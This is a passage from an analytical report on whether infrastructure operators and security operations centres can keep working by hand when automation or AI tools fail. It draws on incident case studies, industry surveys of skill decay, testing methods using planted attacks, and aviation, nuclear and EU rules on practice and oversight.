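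The township may not have needed much manual control. If the local controllers kept running the pumps, staff only had to check for problems, for example by visiting the sites. If each of the township's 15 cellular modems served one site, and each visit took 20 minutes including the drive, one person would need five hours to visit every site once. A tank can overflow in less time than that. The public reports do not describe how F&V monitored the sites in the meantime or how many people it used.

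After the connection was restored, the 15 modems still did not support firewalls. On 24 August the township's trustees postponed a decision on replacing them with models that do, which would cost $14,495, or about $1.60 per resident. Investigators have not published how the attackers got in, so it is unclear whether the new modems would have stopped them.

Even less is public about the British case. A small electricity generator was offline for four days in July 2026, and the *Telegraph* first reported this on 22 August. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed a cyber incident at a small-scale generator. *Iran linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (Envirotec, 2026) quotes him as saying that "nobody lost power" and that the generator was "tiny". It also says that the government had not publicly blamed Iran, but *UK power facility disabled for days after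 suspected state-linked cyberattack* (Jones, 2026) reports that officials had confirmed a link to Iranian hackers. SecurityWeek found that most other coverage relied on the *Telegraph*'s account.

The only published detail about the staff is that they worked for four days to restore operations (eSecurity Planet, *Suspected Iran-Linked Cyberattack Shuts UK Power Generator for Four Days*, 2026). Nobody has said whether they tried to run the generator by hand, whether they could have, or what the attackers had damaged. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the intelligence agency GCHQ, told Zorz in an interview that four days might even be quick, depending on the scale of the attack. The grid could do without such a small generator, so it may have been sensible to leave it off while engineers made sure it was clean. The four-day shutdown is therefore weak evidence that the staff lacked the skill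 to run it by hand.

### Why some organisations coped better

| Case | Duration | Output kept | People needed | Source of the manual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | About 5½ days to the general restart | Small local lines, later one main line for a time | No total published; about 120 shifts of driving by the estimate above | The last veterans, according to the chief executive |
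| Ukrainian grid | 1–6 hours without power, then months of local switching | Nearly all, once crews had closed the breakers | Crews at dozens of substations; no total published | Probably routine field work |
| Norsk Hydro | Weeks of manual work | Nearly all in smelting; about half, then 70–80%, in profiles; almost none in building systems | Most of the workforce on paper; no count of extra staff | Current staff and returning retirees |
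| Vermont hospital | About 28 days without electronic records | About a quarter of chemotherapy patients at first | Not published | Memory, paper forms and older colleagues |
| Alpena Township | Monitoring back by late August | Normal water and sewer service | Not published | The contractor's staff |
| British generator | 4 days | None | Not published | Not published |

The incidents differed most clearly in how much shared information the work required. A Ukrainian crew could close a breaker knowing little more than the state of the substation and the dispatcher's instructions. The profile plants needed their customers' orders, and the cancer nurses needed each patient's history. Colonial had to coordinate 260 delivery points and several kinds of fuel that belonged to other companies. In these last three cases, people could do part of the physical work by hand, but they had lost the records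 they needed to know what to do next. A utility could reduce that problem quite cheaply by printing its most important records every day.

Colonial's size also made manual running harder. Breakers at thirty substations can be closed one after another, and each brings some customers back. A long pipeline is harder to restart in pieces, because the pressure at each pumping station depends on how the next one is running. Colonial's veterans could run local lines, but perhaps no number of veterans could have run the whole system safely within five days. This is consistent with Blount's account, in which the operations team compared manual running with a computer repair that they expected to take only days. They might well have decided differently if they had expected the repair to take three months.

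It is harder to tell how much recent practice helped. Ukraine's crews probably had the most and did best, which fits the studies of pilots and of skill loss. But they also had the simplest job, and none of the six organisations published a pre-attack test of its staff's manual skill. Veterans helped at both Colonial and Hydro, according to company or press accounts, but both companies still lost a great deal of output. Veterans may have been essential for the part that did run, but the evidence fits equally well with younger staff being able to do the same work with good instructions.

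Several of these explanations come from a single source. Colonial's chief executive described the role of the company's veterans when a senator asked him about a failure that had emptied petrol stations, and retirement is a more comfortable explanation than a missing plan. Hydro supplied its own production figures, but it had a reason to be accurate because it also had to report its losses to shareholders. The comparison between Alpena and the supplier's other customers comes from the operator, as reported in a local newspaper. The account of how power was restored in Ukraine is firmer than the others because outside investigators interviewed the companies and examined what the attackers had done.

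The water company in the invented example partly resembles both Alpena and Colonial. Its operators could probably run the pumps from the local panels if the controllers behind those panels still worked. In the July attacks, the intruders had altered the controllers, and someone had to reprogram them on site. That takes different skills from running a pump, and in Alpena a contractor did it. Like an incident-response firm, such a contractor may have other clients waiting after a widespread attack.

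## Surveys of manual readiness and of experienced staff

Few organisations publish tests of how well their staff work without automation, so most of the available figures come from asking people whether they could cope. The most direct questions are in SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), a survey of 696 people in industrial security. SANS sells security training, and seven technology companies sponsored the survey. Several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. These sponsors benefit if readers worry about undetected attacks, but they have less to gain from answers about manual operation, because running a plant by hand does not require a product.

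### Running a plant by hand for more than two days

SANS asked respondents whether their organisation could sustain safe production in critical processes in manual mode for more than 48 hours without the central control system. 15% said it was fully capable, 34% said it was partially capable, and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% presumably gave an answer such as "not capable".

Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, describes them as IT and security professionals. If Muncaster is right, many of them would never run the controls themselves, and some of the 40% who were unsure may work at plants whose operators know the answer. Their uncertainty would still be a problem during an attack, because an engineer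 deciding whether to cut the pumps off from the network needs to know whether anyone can run them afterwards.

The true share of fully capable organisations could therefore be much higher than 15%. If everyone who answered "fully capable" is right, and everyone who did not know works at an organisation that is also fully capable, the share is 55%. If those who did not know are like those who gave an answer, it is 15 out of 60, or 25%. "Partially capable" is harder to interpret, because it could describe a plant that runs at half output for a month or one that runs normally for a day.

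Even a plant that can run fully by hand may not be able to keep going for as long as an outage lasts. A crew that can work by hand for two days on overtime may not be able to do so for three weeks. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey, the facility or system was down for eight to 30 days, and in another 11% for one to three months.

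SANS also asked how soon respondents could restore their most critical facility if an attack forced them to operate manually or rebuild their control systems completely. 27% said within a day, and another 25% expected to need two to seven days. These estimates are not obviously too optimistic, since up to 58% of the ransomware incidents ended within about a week. But Hinton also cites research by Cohesity, a company that sells backup software, that found real recoveries took about twice as long as planned.

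Organisations that tested their plans at least once a year and included control systems in them were more confident, and 46% of them expected to recover within a day. Muncaster writes that they "can" do so, but the figure is based on their own estimates. Testing may have made them faster, or organisations that were already well run may be more likely to test. Only 29% of all respondents tested every year, and 16% had never formally tested.

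According to Hinton, human operators noticed 20% of the incidents reported in the survey, compared with 38% for dedicated OT detection tools and 31% for tools at the edge of the office network. This result is encouraging for silent failures, because operators who are used to watching the plant may catch some attacks that the software misses. These percentages exclude incidents that nobody noticed.

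### Why the executives were more confident

In a separate survey, SANS asked senior security executives what would happen to operations if an attacker fully compromised their office IT. All who answered expected production to continue, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% for a time on manual controls.

Both groups could be right, because they answered different questions. The executives imagined losing the office network, while the practitioners imagined losing the central control system. A water company could well survive the first loss but not the second. "For a time" could also mean less than the 48 hours in the practitioners' question.

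According to Zorz, none of the executives expected even reduced production, but experience gives little support for that view. Colonial Pipeline stopped its whole pipeline after an attack on its office systems, and Norsk Hydro's profile division lost about half its output when the company's network went down.

SANS does not say how many executives took part, only that the group was smaller. The published percentages fit a group of about two dozen, but they also fit larger groups. If 21 randomly chosen executives had answered, as many as 13% of all such executives could still hold the opposite view.

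Few of them had tested their confidence, and Jason Christopher, who wrote the survey report, commented that "an untested assumption is not a capability". Only 14% reported routine technical checks, such as searching the control systems for intruders, and 43% described this work as ad hoc or missing major elements. They also reported that office IT security had to attend their discussion exercises about attacks on control systems in 83% of cases, but plant managers and front-line staff, who would do the manual work, had to attend in only 58%.

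Leaders were also more positive than their staff in three other surveys of security teams, all from 2026.

| Survey | Leaders | Other staff | Limit of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS, security operations | 59% think management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff | 32% think so | Only 69 leaders, who answered separately |
| Swimlane, September | Three-quarters describe AI as extensively deployed | About half do | The two groups work for different organisations |
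| Swimlane, April | Top executives are three times as likely as managers to find that AI works as expected | Managers are the comparison group | Both groups make purchasing decisions, so neither represents analysts |

In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) treats the first of these gaps as a difference in how leaders and practitioners see the same organisation. But the survey did not match leaders with their own staff, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between employers. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 12 points if the 69 leaders and 444 practitioners were random samples.

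The pattern suggests that an organisation should not rely on its executives' opinion of its manual fallback, but its staff may be wrong too. An operator who has never run the plant by hand may underestimate how well the local panels work, and an analyst may blame management for problems that better hiring would not solve.

### Dependence on one or two people

In the industrial survey, 68% of respondents expected that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an attack or put it at severe risk. Only 5% reported no such dependence. The 68% figure does not show how many organisations would be unable to respond, because it combines severe risk with delay, which almost any small team would suffer.

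Zorz calls these key people veterans, like the retired operators that Colonial's chief executive described. They might equally be younger engineers who are the only ones with a controller's password. The remedy depends on what they know. An organisation can write down a password or a wiring plan in an afternoon, but it may take years to train someone to recognise a fault from the sound of a pump.

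Key staff can be unavailable even while they still work for the organisation. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so for about three-quarters of the time the organisation would have to reach them outside work. Suppose the water company has two experts, each of whom can arrive within an hour 80% of the time. If either can do the work, at least one will be available 96% of the time. If the company needs both, because one knows the network and the other knows the pumps, that falls to 64%. Both figures assume that the experts' absences are independent, but colleagues often take the same public holidays, and attackers know when those are.

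Muncaster reports that a third of the organisations in the survey were deploying AI or automation to overcome possible staff shortages, most commonly to detect threats as they happen. This could help if it frees the few experts from routine monitoring so they have time to teach. But if an organisation uses the software as a reason not to replace an expert who leaves, it will have nobody to call when the software fails.

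### How many analysts a SOC has in reserve

Plant operators cannot investigate the attack, so the organisation also needs analysts and incident responders. Crowley's survey of 444 people working in security monitoring gives some idea of how much such staff already depend on AI. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security testing, sponsored the survey. Of the 444 respondents, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's operations.

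Where analysts consult AI only when they choose to, they probably still do much of the investigation themselves, which helps if they have to take over. But a manager who has not defined where AI is used will find it hard to know which skills the team has stopped practising. Crowley worries that a SOC may produce confident, well-written conclusions that nobody has the expertise to challenge.

SOCs are also often small. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common size of a fully staffed team was two to ten people, although 79% of SOCs operated around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes just over four full-time workers, so a team of ten can keep two people on duty and a team of four cannot quite cover a single post. During a long investigation without AI, the same people would have to sort the alerts and rebuild the attacker's timeline while still getting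 time to sleep.

The most common length of service was three to five years. If a quarter of a team leaves each year, only 32% of those who worked at the SOC before it bought its AI will remain after four years. A SOC could run out of staff trained in manual work much sooner than a pipeline company whose operators stay for decades. New hires may bring manual experience from other SOCs, but fewer will have it as more employers automate the same work.

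Asked for the most effective way of keeping staff, 26% of the 2026 respondents named meaningful work, 24% career progression, 16% training and 14% money. This fits the version of the model by Singh, Ghosh and Dai in which workers prefer employers who build their skills. A SOC that lets analysts investigate difficult cases by hand might preserve their skills and also make them more likely to stay.

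It is less clear whether skilled staff also get more out of their tools. Crowley reports satisfaction scores of 2.76 and 2.14 for two groups of SOCs, but describes the higher-scoring group in one place as SOCs with skilled practitioners and in another as SOCs that collect all their data in the central log system. The same scores cannot support both explanations, and only about 150 people completed the survey's section on satisfaction with technology.

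SOC staff may know little about the plant they protect. Only 16% of respondents worked in SOCs that covered all their at-risk smart devices and industrial systems, and 29% in SOCs that covered some.

### Whether AI helps or hinders learning

Swimlane, which sells AI automation to SOCs, surveyed 500 security staff and leaders in the United States and Britain, all at organisations that already used AI. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 24% felt AI had limited their ability to build skills. This result runs against Swimlane's commercial interest, which makes it more credible. But it reflects respondents' impressions, and people who never learned to investigate without AI may not know which skills they lack.

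Job satisfaction does not help identify staff who think AI has held back their skills. Zorz (2026), in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*, compares these respondents with those who thought AI had helped them learn. In the first group, 91% found their work more satisfying because of AI, compared with 92% in the second, so a SOC manager cannot conclude from a lack of complaints that junior staff are learning.

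The respondents were more pessimistic about people who have not yet been hired. Nearly half expected the profession to become harder to enter, with 37% predicting higher requirements for entry-level jobs and 10% predicting fewer chances for juniors to gain experience. Another 41% expected new specialist roles in checking and directing AI. Together, these predictions match the circular dependency that Nath and colleagues saw in plans to turn analysts into supervisors of AI.

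Swimlane also found that 92% of respondents were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. The survey did not test whether they could, and airline pilots' opinions of their own flying were a poor guide to their skill. The question also leaves out the hardest case, in which the AI raises no alert and there is no recommendation to check. Respondents seem to see the danger, since their most common worry about using more AI was that analysts would rely on it too much.

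There is also a serious case that AI helps analysts build their skills. In the same survey, 35% reported more time to investigate complex threats, and 43% were spending less time on repetitive work and more on broader responsibilities. Muncaster also cites a 2025 survey by Abnormal AI, in which 73% of analysts complained that manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers. An analyst probably learns much less from the two-hundredth fake invoice than from one of the first twenty, and may learn more by using the saved time to investigate a real intrusion. The new recruit's use of AI to catch up after a month away also suggests that it can speed up learning.

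BetaNews' *AI moves from optional to essential in cybersecurity, according to new findings* reports that all of the nearly 500 respondents to a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells AI security products, called AI the top business priority for the SOC. Unanimity is rare in an honest survey, and this result may reflect the choice of respondents or answers more than the priorities of SOCs. The respondents' complaints about tedious work are more believable, since analysts made them long before AI could take the work over.

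The two sides disagree mainly about whether analysts spend the time AI saves them on difficult cases or on approving more AI reports. Swimlane's 35% figure suggests that some do get more time for difficult cases, though they may still use AI to investigate them.

Gartner, a company that sells research and advice to technology buyers, has predicted that 75% of SOC teams will lose some of their basic security analysis skills by 2030 because they depend too much on automation and AI. This forecast is based on the judgement of Gartner's analysts, though articles often quote it as a measurement. Gartner has not published a skill test of SOC teams that could support the percentage, or specified how much skill a team must lose to count. If a slight loss is enough, 75% may be too low. If a team counts only when it can no longer investigate an intrusion unaided, there is no evidence to show whether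 the figure should be closer to 10% or 90%.

### Shortages, exhaustion and public agencies

ISC2, which sells professional certificates in cybersecurity, runs the largest regular survey of the workforce. In its 2025 study of more than 16,000 people, 59% reported critical or significant skills shortages in their teams, up from 44% the year before. In 2024, ISC2 estimated that the world was short of 4.8 million security workers. It based that figure on how many staff respondents thought they needed, and employers had never advertised nearly that many jobs. ISC2 stopped publishing such a figure in 2025 because respondents considered a shortage of skills a bigger problem than a shortage of staff.

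Exhaustion leaves fewer people able to take over than the staff list suggests. In the same study, 48% felt exhausted from trying to keep up with new threats and technologies, and 47% felt overwhelmed by their workload. These answers describe ordinary weeks, and a team that already has no slack will find it hard to work day and night after its tools fail, however skilled its members are. AI may be the most practical way to create some slack, which is a good reason to use it even in an organisation that worries about skill decay.

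Official statistics give a firmer count of jobs but contain little information about skill. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 183,000 information security analysts in 2024 and expects their number to grow by 29% by 2034, but it does not count incident responders separately. The British government's *Cyber Security Skills in the UK Labour Market 2024* found a gap in incident-response skills at 48% of businesses, up from 27% in 2020. This measure is also self-reported, since it depends largely on whether the person in charge of security feels confident about handling a breach. Many of the businesses are too small to have a SOC.

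Some organisations count on a public agency for help. CISA, which advises American infrastructure operators and can send them specialists, shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year. The totals do not show how many of those who left were incident responders, but a utility whose emergency plan dates from 2024 should check whether the people it expects to call still work there.

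### Outside responders when many clients need them

Many companies pay an outside firm for the skills they lack. Crowley lists digital forensics and round-the-clock monitoring among the work that SOCs most often outsource, because it requires expensive specialists whom each client needs only occasionally. Outsourcing may help preserve these skills, since a responder who handles 30 intrusions a year for different clients gets far more practice than one who works for a single employer.

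The arrangement works because clients rarely need help at the same time. Suppose a firm has 100 clients and six response teams. Each client needs help once every two years on average, and each job takes a team two weeks. That makes about 50 jobs a year, so about two teams are busy on average. If the attacks are independent, all six will be busy less than 2% of the time.

A zero-day exploit in a common product removes that independence. If attackers use one to break into ten of the clients in the same week, four get a team at once, two more get one when the earlier jobs end, and the last four wait about two weeks. Criminals spread to other machines in about half an hour, so two weeks is a long time, although a company that has isolated its vital systems can wait longer than one that has not.

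The firm can shorten the wait by learning from the first case. Once Eye Security's staff understood one attack on a SharePoint server, they could scan thousands of other servers for the same traces. AI can also speed up the work, as it did at Hugging Face. If each job took one week instead of two, the last four clients would wait one week. These savings are larger when the intruders did much the same thing everywhere than when each victim's network needs its own investigation.

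Local knowledge is harder to share. Outside responders may know the attacker's methods well but not which maintenance connection leads to the pumps or which odd-looking logins are normal. If the only employee who knows these things is on holiday, the outside team starts slowly even when it arrives on time. Clients who depend on outside responders therefore still need someone on their own staff to guide the team.

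Even a single attack can exceed what a city's contractors can handle. When attackers disrupted the computer systems of Saint Paul, Minnesota, in July 2025, Governor Tim Walz called in the National Guard, saying the incident had exceeded the capacity of both the city and commercial responders. The European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve pays private response firms in advance to be available for large incidents. This gives governments a claim on some experts' time but does not create more experts, so the firms' other clients might wait longer during a very widespread attack.

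Suppliers of industrial equipment have the same problem. SANS asked what would happen if a respondent's main automation supplier disappeared overnight, for example through bankruptcy or a catastrophic break-in. Only 10% of respondents said they could carry on indefinitely, and 58% said they would have to stop within a year. Having an overwhelmed supplier is less serious than having none, but after an attack on a widely used controller, many plants could need the same few engineers in the same week.

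### What answers about untested capacity are worth

Managers can reliably report some facts, such as whether the company held an exercise last year, how many analysts work at night and whether the contract with an outside firm guarantees a response time. The finding that 16% of industrial respondents had never formally tested their plans is therefore more reliable than the finding that 15% were fully capable of manual operation. An answer of "I don't know" is also useful when it comes from someone who would have to make the decision.

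Survey answers about future performance are much weaker evidence, whether they are confident or pessimistic. In its 2025 industrial survey, SANS Institute found that only 14% of respondents felt fully prepared for emerging threats. Organisations that included field technicians in their discussion exercises rated their readiness 1.7 times as high as those that did not. The technicians may have exposed problems that the organisations then fixed, or their presence may only have made people feel better prepared.

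A small validation study would help more than a larger survey, because collecting more answers reduces the effect of chance but not the gap between what people believe they can do and what they can do. If researchers visited 30 randomly chosen plants that considered themselves fully capable, asked them to run a critical process by hand, and saw 15 succeed, they could estimate that between about 32% and 68% of such plants had judged themselves correctly. They could then correct the surveys' headline figures for overconfidence. Even without visits, they could begin to check for overconfidence by asking when staff last did the work without the automation, for how long, and what went wrong.

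## Drills, tests and rules that keep manual skill in practice

An organisation has to test its people to know whether they can take over, because their own opinion is weak evidence. Gan and Gan, who used a model to show how a better tool can leave people less able to take over, also describe a way to measure that ability. A SOC could use it with few changes.

### Testing analysts with planted attacks

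The SOC first decides which kind of attack its people must be able to find, how quickly, and which records they would still have if the AI failed. It then needs test cases, and real intrusions are too rare to supply enough of them, so Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among already verified cases. Programmers have long tested their checks this way, adding faults on purpose and counting how many the checks catch. A SOC could insert the traces of a staged break-in into a copy of its logs, next to harmless activity from the same week.

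Analysts judge one set of cases without the AI and a fresh set with it. The examiner counts missed attacks and false alarms and calculates the sensitivity index *d'* for each set. The AI also judges the cases without the analysts.

These scores show whether the analysts add anything when they work with the AI. For example, unaided analysts who catch 50% of the planted attacks and flag 5% of the clean cases have a *d'*² of 2.71. If the AI alone scores 6.25 and the two use independent evidence, together they should reach 8.96 and catch 91% of the attacks at the same false-alarm rate. If they catch only 80%, their joint score is about 6.25, no better than the AI's. The analysts may be accepting its verdicts without thinking, or both may be using the same clues. Gan and Gan's method measures the combined size of these two effects but cannot separate them. Part of the shortfall may also arise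 because the AI gives only a yes or no, which provides less information than a graded score.

Repeating the AI's part of the test on new cases from current work can reveal a failure that the AI's console doesn't show. If the AI's *d'* drops from one month to the next, it has become worse at finding this kind of attack.

To measure skill decay, the SOC repeats the analysts' test at intervals and records how much unaided investigation and training each person did in between. Job titles and course attendance are not enough to show this. After several rounds, a statistician can estimate how much skill analysts keep between tests and how much they gain from practice. The SOC also records how long trainees take to become competent and how soon outside help could arrive, because a team that has to wait longer needs more skill in reserve.

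### What the test could show in one SOC

With 100 planted attacks and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan calculate a standard error of about 0.25 in *d'* for a team that catches half the attacks. The 95% confidence interval around this team's *d'* of 1.645 therefore runs from about 1.16 to 2.13. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the team's true detection rate could be from 31% to 69%. The test would show that the team falls well short of a 90% target, but could not distinguish a team that catches 40% of attacks from one that catches 60%.

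A decline is even harder to detect because the earlier and later scores are both uncertain. The detection rate would have to drop from 50% to about 25% between two such tests for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 400 clean cases in each test, the standard error falls to 0.16, and a drop to about 33% would be enough. Extra clean cases help because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of clean cases that analysts flag.

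The staff time is manageable. Tickets at the university SOC took an average of 15.9 minutes by hand, so 200 cases would take about 53 hours, or a little over five hours for each of ten analysts. But the results would measure only the team's performance, because each analyst would have seen about ten planted attacks, too few to show whether that analyst could cope alone.

The test also differs from normal work because analysts who know that half the cases are attacks will look harder than on an ordinary night, when almost every alert is false. The examiner can reduce this problem by slipping planted cases into the normal queue, but then someone must be ready to stop an analyst from disconnecting a healthy server. Sorting alerts also requires a very low false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure in a small test. A team that wrongly flags one harmless alert in a thousand has a 90% chance of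 flagging none in a test with 100 clean cases, and *d'* cannot be calculated from a rate of zero without a statistical correction. The test therefore suits later decisions, such as whether a suspicious login belongs to an intruder, better than the first sorting of thousands of alerts.

Planted cases, like Bainbridge's simulators, cannot reproduce an unknown exploit. But an examiner can imitate the effects of one by starting the case after the break-in and removing the records that an unmonitored appliance would not have kept. The analysts then have to work from the remaining evidence, as they would at the water company.

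Finding an attack is only one of the five acts of override, and *d'* does not measure speed. Gan and Gan recommend adding a time limit when a late answer would be useless, so a SOC could count an attack found after the deadline as missed. An observer with a stopwatch may be enough to test the other four acts. The water company could time the night shift as it reverses one of the AI's blocks and cuts the link to the pumps. It could then measure how long operators can hold the pressure and chlorine steady from the local panels, and have an engineer rebuild one spare controller from a backup. An average of these results would be of little use, because excellent analysts cannot make up for operators who are unable to run the pumps.

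### Whether exercises improve later performance

Many organisations rehearse only through discussion exercises, also called tabletops, in which a facilitator describes an attack in stages and the participants explain what they would do. These exercises are an easy way to discover that two departments each expect the other to call the supplier, or that nobody on the night shift is allowed to disconnect the pumps. But participants do not practise technical skills, because they can say "we would isolate the plant" without knowing how to do it.

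In a live drill, people do the work on real or realistic systems. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs a large drill called Locked Shields, in which national teams defend simulated networks against a team of attackers. In November 2018, the American research agency DARPA had utility crews restart a blacked-out test grid on Plum Island, near New York, while a red team kept attacking it. Public accounts of large cyber exercises don't indicate that organisers routinely take away participants' AI tools, so a good result may be weak evidence of how well participants would perform without them.

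It is also uncertain how much people learn. Kaie Maennel, Rain Ottis and Olaf Maennel studied Locked Shields in 2017 and wrote that the evidence of learning from such exercises was often anecdotal. They proposed recording the time at five points in each incident so organisers could see whether teams became faster from one exercise to the next. No one appears to have published an evaluation in which security staff were retested without AI months after an exercise and compared with similar staff who did not take part.

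Medicine has better evidence. The review that Gan and Gan cite on simulators, by William McGaghie and colleagues, pooled 14 comparisons and found a large advantage for simulator training. At one hospital, Jeffrey Barsuk and colleagues used simulators to train doctors to insert central lines, which are tubes into large veins. Bloodstream infections in an intensive care unit then fell from 3.20 to 0.50 per 1,000 days of central-line use. Another unit in the same hospital had a rate of 5.03 over the whole study. The researchers did not assign units at random, and inserting a central line follows a fixed procedure, unlike investigating an intrusion.

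A small experiment with pilots is more relevant to unfamiliar attacks. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise dealing with control failures in a simulator, ten in a predictable way and ten in an unpredictable and varied way. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice but did better in a later surprise test, where the pilots had to apply what they had learned to a new situation. The experiment does not show how long the advantage lasts, but it suggests that a SOC should vary its drills and accept that analysts will look worse while practising. A team that rehearses the same ransomware attack every year may mostly be learning how to respond to that particular attack.

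### Jobs in which the law requires practice

American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Gan and Gan explain that anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

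Seven shifts are about 11% of a full-time worker's quarter, but an operator can work all seven while the plant runs normally under automation. The annual test and the practice with abnormal events are probably more useful for the skills needed in a failure. If a SOC copied only the shift requirement, its analysts would regularly sit at the console but might never investigate anything without the AI.

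American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. This is a very low minimum. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains who averaged about three times as many landings, and a quarter of them still went outside the licence limits. The rule also does not require pilots to fly by hand between take-off and landing.

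The US Federal Aviation Administration tried to fill that gap in January 2013 by encouraging airlines to include more manual flying in normal flights and in training, because pilots do not reinforce those skills while the automation is flying. Three years later, the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation reported that the agency lacked any procedure for making sure pilots kept up their manual skills, and could not readily tell how often they flew by hand. A SOC manager who encourages analysts to work without the AI from time to time would also struggle to tell whether they stay in practice unless somebody records when they do it.

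Rules for the North American power grid concentrate on restoring electricity after a blackout. Binding standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require transmission companies to train their control-room operators in restoration every year, and regional coordinators to hold two restoration drills or simulations a year. Field crews with unusual restoration tasks need only two hours of training every two years. Crews that switch breakers in their normal work get far more practice, but the rule matters for tasks that come up only during restoration.

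NERC also requires utilities to test the cyberattack response plans for their more important systems at least every 15 months, though a discussion exercise is enough. The largest control centres must also rehearse their recovery plans in a realistic environment every three years.

European financial regulation comes closer to testing people. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires important banks and other financial firms that supervisors select to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. The defending staff are not supposed to know it is a test. The exercise shows how a firm's people and tools perform together, but the firm does not have to switch off its AI.

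All these rules count hours, landings or tests, because inspectors can check these easily. Gan and Gan propose keeping three elements of the reactor rules for people who check an AI's work: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how well people must detect errors, not on a number of hours. In a SOC, an analyst who scores well after two unaided shifts a quarter would not have to work seven.

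### Voluntary guidance for infrastructure operators

In December 2025, nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by CISA (US) and ASD's ACSC (Australia), published joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). They warned that heavy reliance on AI may cause plant staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI or another system fails, and that operators may miss safety information if the AI misses it.

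The agencies recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or what the operator can see and hear. This prepares them for a silent failure, because an operator who checks a pump directly can notice a mistake without an alert from the AI. The agencies also recommend having a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual work, and setting thresholds for switching the AI off. But the guidance is voluntary and does not specify hours of practice or a schedule of drills.

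In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, started CI Fortify, a programme that asked critical infrastructure operators to prepare to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. The agency acknowledged that people would probably have to do by hand any automated work that crosses the boundary of the isolated systems, and that some operators might not have the staff for it.

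CISA launched an American version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to plan for safe isolated operation "for weeks to months" and to practise replacing systems or switching to manual work. It has also begun to assess a few operators' ability to work in isolation. The regional offices that are important to these assessments have lost many staff, though CISA has permission to hire 329 people across the agency. The targets are ambitious, because only 15% of respondents in the industrial survey thought their organisation could fully manage 48 hours by hand, and three months is about 45 times as long.

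In July 2026, the two agencies and their partners published technical advice on how to isolate a plant. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends a graduated plan, in which the operator decides beforehand what will trigger each step. Its example is an imaginary electricity transmission company that would

1. stop remote workers from reaching the OT,
2. stop remote access to the OT from its own premises,
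3. cut every link between the OT and other networks,
4. cut its less important links with other OT networks,
5. isolate the vital systems completely.

A graduated plan makes it easier to act on incomplete evidence. At the water company, a night-shift engineer who sees one odd alert might hesitate to isolate everything, but could block remote workers' access at two in the morning with little harm to the service.

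The agency also advises operators to test the isolation of all vital systems periodically, because testing only some may miss a dependency. For example, if the pump controls check passwords on an office server, operators could be locked out as soon as they cut the link. The plan should also exist on paper. The agency doesn't specify how often to test, and iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that the agency cannot enforce its advice. The Department of Home Affairs would decide whether any of it becomes compulsory in Australia.

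Isolating a plant's systems may also cut off its AI defence. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* lists cloud-hosted tools, remote monitoring and supplier support among the things operators should expect to lose. A plant whose AI defence runs in a supplier's cloud would have to depend on its local tools and people. Isolated systems also miss software updates, and staff have to move data on USB sticks or similar devices, which can carry malware, so someone has to keep looking for intruders after the systems are isolated.

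### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require human oversight only for AI that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the AI must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Neither article requires these people to practise without the AI or to pass a test of unaided performance.

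Knowing about automation bias may not do much to reduce it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, as Gan and Gan summarise it, found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven division of responsibility between the companies that provide an AI and the organisations that use it. A provider can build in a warning about overreliance, but it cannot give a customer's staff time to check the AI's work.

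These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A later standard could still include practice or testing.

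Most AI tools in a SOC will probably remain outside these duties. Under the Act's introductory text, components used only for cybersecurity do not count as high-risk safety components in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of an AI that monitors a power grid's networks for intruders and alerts security staff. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists this system as out of scope but includes an AI that measures water pressure.

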